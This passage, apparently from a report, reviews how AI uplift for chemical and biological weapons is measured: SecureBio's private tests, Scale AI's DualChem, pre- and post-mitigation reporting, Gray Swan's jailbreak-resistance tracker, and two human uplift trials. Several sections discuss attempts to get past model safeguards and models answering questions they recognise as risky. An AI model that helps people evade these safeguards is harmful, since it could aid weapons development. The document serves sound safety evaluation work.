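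The ABC-Bench paper also argues that its tasks test abilities that the public literature already documents. This is convincing for the two tasks with published instructions. But the paper says elsewhere that Screening Evasion has no published protocol, and gives this as the reason models found it hardest. The lack of a protocol is a good reason to withhold that task's instructions, but it also means that the claim about public literature doesn't hold for all the tasks. The paper recommends that developers restrict the ability to evade screening in all models and offer the other two abilities through tiered access.

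Without the instructions, outsiders can't judge how well the wording hid the task's purpose, which could change the refusal rate, or how much the wording helped the models, which could change the score.

### What outsiders lose

SecureBio has a reason to withhold questions besides the information hazard. A question that gets into training data may no longer measure ability, because the model has memorized the answer.

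The safest approach is to leave out hazardous material altogether, as the VCT does, because even a leak of the whole test would do limited harm. But outsiders then have to trust SecureBio's judgement about how closely the safe questions track the dangerous ability. The HPCT offers a partial check because its questions are closer to that ability, and GPT-5.5 and Beam far exceed the experts on both tests. However, the HPCT also consists of questions, so it can't show whether either test predicts what a person could do in a laboratory.

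Outsiders can't check a test's answer key if the questions are private. This matters more as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. Outside criticism led WMDP's makers to remove unsuitable questions, but only people with access to a private test can find such problems in it.

Sharing the questions with selected developers restores some of that scrutiny. When Reflection AI ran three of SecureBio's tests, it noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat valid answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected for this. Otherwise, those models would have looked less capable, and so safer, than they were.

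But a developer testing its own model has an interest in the result, and it may change the test. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit on Fragment Design, while Reflection AI required a submission to pass every check. For Screening Evasion, Reflection AI had a jury of three language models grade the answers, although Liu and colleagues recommend algorithmic scoring over grading by models. Scores reported under the same test name may therefore not be comparable, and most readers can't rerun the test to find out how much the changes affect the scores.

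SecureBio does not share every test. It deliberately keeps ABLE for independent assessment, according to a note by SecureBio's Ben Mueller published with Donoughe's post. ABLE tests whether agents can use specialised biological AI tools in a dual-use protein-design project. Withholding it protects the test from developers who might tune their models to it, but also means that nobody outside SecureBio can repeat the result.

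Since June 2026, SecureBio has published its scores on a dashboard that covers more than three years and nine companies. In its statement of principles, SecureBio says it reports only summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them. Readers can follow the trend but, as with WMDP, they can't tell how dangerous the topics are that a model still gets wrong.

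They also can't resolve discrepancies. SecureBio's April report gives GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2% on WCB. Its June report gives GPT-5.6 Sol 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The scores may differ because the April figure came from a pre-release version. An outsider with the questions could check this by testing the released model.

SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests to detect leaks. These are distinctive sequences of characters that should not appear anywhere else, so finding one online, or getting a model to reproduce it, suggests that the test has leaked. The method misses any copy without the string, such as a paraphrase, and outsiders can't search for a string they don't know.

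SecureBio also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the other tasks. A model that does much worse on the holdout set might have seen the other tasks in training. This check can catch leaks that a canary string would miss, but only SecureBio can run it.

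## DualChem: testing dual-use chemistry

An answer key can show whether a model's reply is correct, but not whether the model should have given it. SecureBio's question tests avoid this problem because they measure only what a model knows. A test that also tries to judge a model's caution has to address the problem, which is particularly difficult in chemistry.

### One answer, two uses

A student whose reaction keeps giving an impure product might ask a model how to purify it. Someone making a poison could ask the same question and benefit from the same reply. A grader who sees only the question and the reply can't tell whether answering was a mistake.

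*It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a researcher with a PhD in chemistry, explains why sorting questions by substance doesn't solve this. The risk depends on the molecule, the quantity, the reaction conditions and the intended use, and changing just one of these can change the risk radically. Biology tests, by contrast, can often be organised around something identifiable, such as a pathogen. The author doubts that questions about a list of 500 dangerous chemicals would be enough, because knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from being able to help someone produce it.

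The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, has a similar concern about AI tools for planning chemical syntheses. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these tools speed up research but could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

Refusing every question about a toxic substance would not be safe either. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), which introduced an earlier public benchmark, gives the example of a user who asks a model about the health hazards of a pesticide, is wrongly told it is safe, and is accidentally poisoned. A refusal would have been little help to that user, who needed a correct answer.

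Automated grading adds to the problem. Many safety benchmarks use language models as judges, and *SciHazard* (2026) criticises these judges for lacking subject expertise and tending to rely on superficial features of the wording. Such a judge might pass a dangerous reply because it is written in dry technical language, or fail a safety warning because it names a poison.

### What Scale AI built

DualChem consists of 600 questions that could plausibly come from either a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful aims. Scale AI, the data company that also helped make WMDP, developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with the AI centre of NIST, the US standards agency. It is the first benchmark to come out of that agreement. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), experts from the centre and elsewhere in the US government advised on its scope and how to classify the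 questions.

Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked each one. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis procedures, purification, validation and information management. This grouping follows the stages of laboratory work rather than a list of substances, roughly as the essay on chemistry and biology recommends. Sehwag's announcement lists these areas but doesn't include any of the questions.

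In *DualChem: Measuring LLM Uplift and Dual-Use Risk Awareness in Chemistry*, Scale AI tested more than 30 models. It measured how accurately they answered chemistry questions and, separately, whether they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

### How much help the models give

The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. These scores are for models working alone, so they don't measure uplift. DualChem also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one.

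A gain of 16 percentage points is large, since it raises the number of correct answers by half. But someone who copied an average model's answers would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the participants who had help. The participants may have rejected some good advice or used a weaker model. Sehwag does not name the model in the announcement, so it is hard to tell how much the participants contributed themselves.

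The size of the uplift also depends on what the unaided participants were allowed to use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) compares novices who have a language model with novices who have only the internet. Sehwag does not specify whether DualChem's unaided participants could search the web. If they could not, some of the 16 points might come simply from being able to look things up.

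The participants were chemistry graduates, who know what to ask and can spot some bad answers. Complete beginners might gain less because they lack those skills, or more because they start with less knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute calls human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is, but says they are slow and expensive. As a cheaper alternative, it has designed long-form tasks in which a model must write helpful instructions for scientific work, and experts write the grading guidance. These tasks test planning and reasoning as well as knowledge, but they don't measure how well a user follows the instructions, and a user may misunderstand even good ones.

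### Whether the models recognise risk

Models often identified a DualChem question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag reports that, across the models, recognising a risk was only weakly connected to refusing to answer.

The following invented results for 100 questions show what a weak connection could look like.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dual-use | 12 | 68 |
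| Not flagged | 1 | 19 |

This model refuses 15% of the questions it flags and 5% of the others. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here φ is about 0.12, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean that the model refused exactly the questions it flagged.

This pattern isn't necessarily a failure, though Sehwag presents it as one that standard tests miss. Scale AI chose questions that legitimate researchers might ask, so a model that refused everything it flagged would be useless to many chemists. If experts considered 65 of the 80 flagged questions harmless in almost any realistic setting, answering those 65 would be right, and the important question would be whether the 12 refusals fell among the other 15.

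Another of Scale AI's results is therefore more worrying. When it asked models to rate the severity of dual-use scenarios that experts had labelled benign or harmful, the ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' judgements. A model that notices a sensitive topic but can't tell which cases are serious has no good basis for deciding when to refuse. How bad this is depends partly on how often the experts agreed with one another, which Sehwag does not report. If chemists often disagree about a scenario, no model could match all of them.

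Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough in ambiguous cases. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, recommends separating what a system can do from what it has permission to do. For automated laboratories, it suggests measures such as identity checks, restrictions on the chemicals in stock and staged authorisation. Identity checks help establish who is asking a question, which the text alone does not show, but they are much harder to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

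### Results before and after safeguards

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had already argued for measuring knowledge and refusal together. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report test results for each model both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation").

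A developer that publishes only one of these results leaves out information that matters for release. If a model has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses harmful requests, the developer might offer it through a controlled service but should not publish its weights. If the model lacks the knowledge and refuses poorly, releasing it may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model.

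*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to four models in a case study. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead used accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They also rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon and recorded how often each model complied.

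| Model | WMDP chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

These results support reporting both WMDP scores and compliance rates. GPT-4o and o1 had similar WMDP scores, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1, but o1 scored considerably higher on WMDP.

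The case study's conclusions about particular models are much weaker. Bowen and colleagues counted a model as highly capable if its accuracy was above 60% and as too compliant if its compliance rate was above 20%, and they say both thresholds are arbitrary. They therefore described Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as having limited dangerous knowledge, even though all four models beat the human baseline of 43%. The accuracy threshold would also no longer separate the strongest models from modest ones, since even Meta's fairly small Code World Model exceeds it.

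Bowen and colleagues surveyed what developers had published and found that OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not define the term or give results with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Meta described its weapons-related evaluation of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. Outside evaluators also mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because they had no access to other versions. That has since changed in some cases. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards.

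The proposal faces two practical objections. First, a version without safeguards may not exist, because developers can train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. They would then have to make a separate version for testing. Second, detailed results could be sensitive. Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of whether a model crossed a threshold set in advance, as long as government bodies could see the details. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked developers to compare risk with and without safeguards.

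### Gray Swan's test of chemical safeguards

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses, publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks, Chemical Misuse Safeguards, measures how well 54 models withstand attempts to obtain help with chemical weapons. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so lower is better. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data and to avoid giving readers a collection of attacks.

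The tracker listed these results for three models released in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical (%) | Biological (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

All three did slightly better on the chemical test than on the biological one. This is poor evidence that developers guard better against chemical misuse, because the biological attempts may have been harder to resist.

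A low success rate per attempt can also be less reassuring than it looks. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten attempts, that is about 13% at a rate of 1.4% and 44% at a rate of 5.7%. But real attempts are not independent. Someone who fails repeatedly may be using an approach that never works, or may learn from each failure, and a developer may suspend the account.

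Gray Swan's results are compatible with DualChem's finding that models usually answer questions they recognise as risky. Gray Swan tests requests for help with weapons, which a model should clearly refuse, while DualChem's questions could come from an ordinary chemist. A model could do very well on Gray Swan's test and still help someone who never mentions a weapon. Gray Swan's success rate also does not show how much the resulting answer would help.

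### Whether chemistry has fewer tests than biology

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that developers measure biological risk in detail and largely assume that the results cover chemistry. It cites OpenAI's risk framework, which combines the two fields in one category and uses biological tests as the indicator. The commentary also claims that the OPCW report acknowledges the drawbacks of this practice, but the report's executive summary contains no such criticism. To support the claim, *Mind the Chemical Gap* cites an "independent commentary on the report" that dates from November 2025, four months before the report came out.

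Developers' own documents provide better evidence. xAI's Grok 4.20 card includes a single chemistry test. In its report on Beam, Reflection AI based its conclusion about biological weapons on tests of knowledge, agentic tasks and refusals, and on a study with human participants. It used WMDP to assess chemical knowledge.

These examples show that some developers test biology more thoroughly, but they don't establish how many public tests exist in each field. The surveys by Prandi and colleagues and by Emmerson and colleagues put chemical and biological weapons in a single category. Several of the most informative biology tests, such as the VCT, are not fully public. Chemistry also has more safety benchmarks than one might expect from developers' reports. ChemSafetyBench has more than 30,000 items on the properties, legal use and synthesis of chemicals. Gray Swan tests the same number of models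 in chemistry as in biology.

Biology does seem to be ahead on some types of test. In July 2026, *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presented BioSecBench-Refusal, a biological counterpart to DualChem's combination of risk recognition and refusal.

Meanwhile, three capability benchmarks for chemistry appeared in November 2026 alone. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,078 tasks from across the research cycle, and the best of 14 models scored 0.545 out of 1. *ChemInsight* (2026) introduced 203 difficult questions, mainly in organic chemistry, whose answers a search engine can't find. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* presented MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry questions. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available points and GPT-5.6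 Sol 58.2%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at working out molecular structures, with 95.4%, but earned about half the points for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties.

*Mind the Chemical Gap* also notes that existing chemistry benchmarks don't test whether a model can help analysts detect a weapons programme from public information such as trade records and satellite images. Test makers could publish such a benchmark in full, because its questions would not explain how to make anything. The main obstacle is a shortage of confirmed cases to use as correct answers.

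## Two human trials with opposite headline results

In DualChem's small uplift test, chemistry graduates answered questions with and without a language model. Two research teams ran larger studies with biology novices in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Active Site, a research nonprofit, had novices do laboratory work and found no significant difference between those with AI and those with only the internet. Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices problems to solve on a computer and reported that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate.

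### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about four fifths were undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

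An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

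The participants attempted a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid, three core tasks and a final measurement task. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together model the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. However, the team used only low-risk materials and a virus that does not cause disease, and it chose unrelated materials for the different tasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could try as often as they liked.

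Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not. Participants submitted samples under code names, two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected them, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing them. Active Site registered the main outcome before the trial and the analysis plan before anyone learned who was in which group. It lowered the target for the virus task after the trial ended, because the original was unrealistic with the quantities supplied, but it was still blind to the groups at that point.

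### Four successes against five

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.052 / 0.066 ≈ 0.79

The point estimate is that success was about a fifth less likely with AI, but one more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18.

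A standard approximation shows how uncertain the ratio is. It works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.79, which gives about 0.22 to 2.8 after converting back from logarithms. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, so the width of the interval depends far more on the number of successes (nine) than on the number of participants (153).

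The interval contains 2, so the result is compatible with AI doubling a novice's chance of success. Suppose the true rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it. On average, three people would succeed without AI and six with it, but in about one trial in ten the AI group would still have fewer successes, as it did here.

Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a non-significant result was likely even if AI did double them. The trial is much better evidence against the very large effect the team had planned for.

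Other people had expected a large effect too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8% and 16%. These groups are small, so the ranking is uncertain, but the virologists may well have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner.

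### Signs of help short of completion

Results for the separate tasks look somewhat better for AI.

| Task | Internet only (%) | With AI (%) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78 | 82 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55 | 69 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 16 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12 | 18 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
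| Measuring RNA | 7 | 10 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells comes closest (p = 0.059), and it is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, of whom 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so this could be due to chance. But people with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

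Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounts for differences in ability between participants and uses the results for each task to refine the estimates for the others. In this model, AI makes success on a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They conclude that average uplift was probably modest. This is a fair reading, but they chose the model after seeing the results, and the interval still includes a doubling.

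They also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 of 17. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early advantage tends to carry through. A separate analysis of how far each person got avoids this problem and puts the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

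Active Site explains the contrast with the main outcome by saying that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. That would be true if success on each task were independent of success on the others. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 1.2% without AI and 2.0% with it, far below the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The same few people must have succeeded at several tasks, partly because only those who had grown cells could start on the virus. The main outcome therefore depends heavily on a handful of unusually capable novices, who may have needed AI least.

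### Problems on a computer

The Scale AI and SecureBio study had fewer participants and many more questions. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, who answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The team randomly assigned another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, to work with or without AI on long coding tasks, usually one each. The eight sets of tasks included the VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours.

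The figure of 4.16 has a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, which the paper labels an odds-ratio interval. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The odds of a correct answer rose by more:

(0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.9

This is close to 4.16, allowing for rounding, so the headline number is almost certainly an odds ratio. "4.16 times as accurate" therefore overstates the gain a little, though the effect is still very large.

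The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, all except the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The comparison was not quite even, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on most of them. The extra time clearly did little for novices without AI, but it might have helped a virologist more.

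On most tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored about half as high as models alone, so many would have scored higher by copying a model's answer. The novices beat the best single model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but this result is hard to trust because some participants had found questions from that test posted in full online.

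The sample is the study's main weakness. The ten people in the first group did all the written tests, most with about two people per question, so much of the result depends on how those ten people work. Some participants in both groups, though novices in biology, had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which could make the uplift larger than an ordinary beginner would get.

AI did not help on every task. On a long virology design task, people without it scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI did not help there because everyone had received the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's value on other tasks may come from finding the right source. However, the task's instructions left out a required section, so the result is weak evidence either way. On ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task, neither group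 scored any points.

The paper's strongest claim about safeguards has less support than its other claims. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. They got this figure by having language models label the participants' notes. The same labelling recorded refusals by a model for 22% of participants in the condition without AI, where there was no model to refuse, so it can't be very reliable.

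### Why the headlines differ

Both studies used models from roughly the same months, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the larger effect on computer tasks.

The results differ partly because of how well people did without AI. The VCT excludes questions that a web search can answer, so novices with only the internet were almost certain to score badly, which made a large ratio possible. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The internet is also a strong alternative to AI for practical work. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

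The trials also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many separate problems, so every correct answer counted. On Active Site's main outcome, someone who completed two core tasks and narrowly failed the third got no credit. Active Site's results on intermediate steps are closer to an average score, and they lean towards the AI group, though by much less than a factor of four.

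An expert has already phrased the test question, and a correct answer completes it. In a laboratory, someone also has to carry out the answer, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem even in tasks done on a computer, where participants with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

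How people used the models may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, an obvious way to ask about cells that look unhealthy. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Skill in using AI may have made little difference, or people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

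These results are compatible because AI in mid-2025 could greatly improve a novice's answers to difficult biology questions while only modestly improving the same person's chance of finishing a laboratory procedure. A developer that had only the question scores would probably have overestimated how much its model helped in practice.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

Some people saw Active Site's result as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge still protects against misuse by novices. Others thought the models had not been good enough. Which explanation is right matters for safety, because models can improve quickly, but the need for manual skill might remain a barrier for much longer.

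*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on the DNA task, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND jointly ran the analysis. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose which of the supplied materials to combine and how. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited AI well.

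In the AI group, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and only 12 completed the task. Many had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong combination and another four the wrong method. Active Site's original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, which made it look as though most people had a good plan and failed at the bench.

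That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the hands-on step was 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues are rightly cautious in saying it "could be as high as" 41%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is roughly 26% to 59%. People who planned well were probably also more careful at the bench, so the others might have done worse even with a correct plan.

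The reanalysis suggests that poor manual skill alone does not explain the weak result on this task. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong advice on this task. Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed.

The other tasks also fit poorly with the idea that AI helps with thinking but not with hands-on work. The clearest sign of benefit was in growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the people without AI also succeeded, so a motivated beginner with videos, good equipment and eight weeks to practise can acquire at least some tacit knowledge. The AI group did worse only on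 the DNA task, which involved a lot of planning.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift. As a rough calculation, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group against 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who planned badly were as skilled at the lab work as the others, but it suggests that a trial with 2025 models is a poor guide to what current models can do.

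The forecasters expected much less change. According to Parry and colleagues, after the forecasters learned the result, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete all three core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They had overestimated the 2025 result, so they may have overcorrected.

### What trials cost and what benchmarks can replace

In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, Jasper Götting, who led the work on the VCT, ranks the kinds of evidence about AI and biological risk from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models on a computer, trials in which people do real laboratory work, and actual incidents or near misses. He considers Active Site's laboratory trial the only one so far that is large enough to count.

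Götting defends benchmarks mainly on cost. He estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. Testing each new model on an existing benchmark costs a fraction of what developing the benchmark did.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, gives figures in a piece for METR that make the cost gap look smaller. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He adds that models often beat the experts on a new benchmark within months, which makes it much less useful for ruling out danger. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a lack of skilled people to run them, as Active Site's took a team of four more than a year.

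Righetti is persuasive on the cost of one trial of this size, but a trial of this size could not settle the question. The number of people needed in each group, for a 90% chance of detecting a difference with the one-sided test that Active Site planned, is approximately

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For the rates that Active Site expected, this gives 72, close to the 75 it aimed for. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, it gives about 350, or 700 people in total. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, according to Righetti, so the price would not rise in proportion, but it would rise. An easier set of tasks, or a longer trial, might be a cheaper way to get more successes to compare.

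Trials are also slow. Righetti counts four frontier models released while Active Site's trial was running, and developers usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide, and using the benchmarks for each release in between. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

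Götting proposes connecting the two kinds of evidence with an idea from vaccine research. Vaccine scientists use "correlates of protection", such as an easily measured immune response, to estimate whether a vaccine will prevent disease. He suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark scores that predict how much a model would help people in a laboratory. Researchers would search a trial's records for places where a model's advice helped or failed, and check whether a benchmark task detects the same strength or weakness. If one does, they could run it on every new model.

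The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a first step in this direction, since it found a specific failure and checked newer models for it. Establishing a correlation will take much more, because one trial provides only one very uncertain estimate of uplift. Active Site's participants could also switch freely between models, so it's hard to tell from its results whether models with better scores helped more. The computer-based study suggests that the relationship may also vary between tests. Novices with AI roughly matched the models' average score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but reached only about 70% of the models' score on LAB-Bench and half on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test.

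### How much evidence is enough

Before either trial, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that concern about AI and biological weapons was greater than the evidence supported. They reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. One, with about a dozen students, had no comparison group that used only the internet. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic tested Claude 3 and reported "minor uplift" but did not give the number of participants.

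Peppin and colleagues called for experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions, and for more precise threat models, which describe who might cause harm and by what steps. They also wanted researchers to study the whole chain from intention to release, including access to materials, skills and facilities, because information is only an early part of that chain.

Active Site's trial meets much of this demand, with a control group, blind assessment and real laboratory work. But the team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial covers only the middle of the chain. The computer-based study covers less of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how their findings carry over to physical laboratories, but they also conclude that AI may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological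 weapons.

Uplift at one stage would still matter in a study of the whole chain. If several stages must all succeed and AI doubles the chance of one, it doubles the chance of the whole, provided that the other stages stay the same. But if the other stages are very unlikely to succeed, the whole remains very unlikely even after doubling. Forecasters' estimates reflect a similar view. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that human action, accidental or deliberate, would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3% before the trial's result and 0.2% after it. If a future trial found that AI raised success on the core tasks fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the median would be 0.7%, roughly double the estimate from before the trial's result.

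Peppin and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the early studies as evidence that models gave no meaningful help. A small study that finds no significant effect may have been unable to detect one, as Active Site's main result illustrates. Götting warns that people may conclude "no risk" from a trial when they should conclude that "this design can't see the risk".

The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues hold that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, though they also say that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. Götting replies that wrongly declaring a model safe could do far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous, so developers can't wait for the best evidence. His argument is convincing for precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as a filter on a model that a company runs itself,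 but less so for measures that would seriously restrict legitimate research, where better evidence would be worth the delay.

Neither study involved the people Götting thinks are most likely to carry out the first attacks, those who could almost manage one already and need only a little extra help. Righetti calls for pilot trials with experts to begin now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and realistic tasks for experts would need closer oversight than the harmless ones Active Site gave its novices.

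## The Claude Opus 4 decision and what developers disclose

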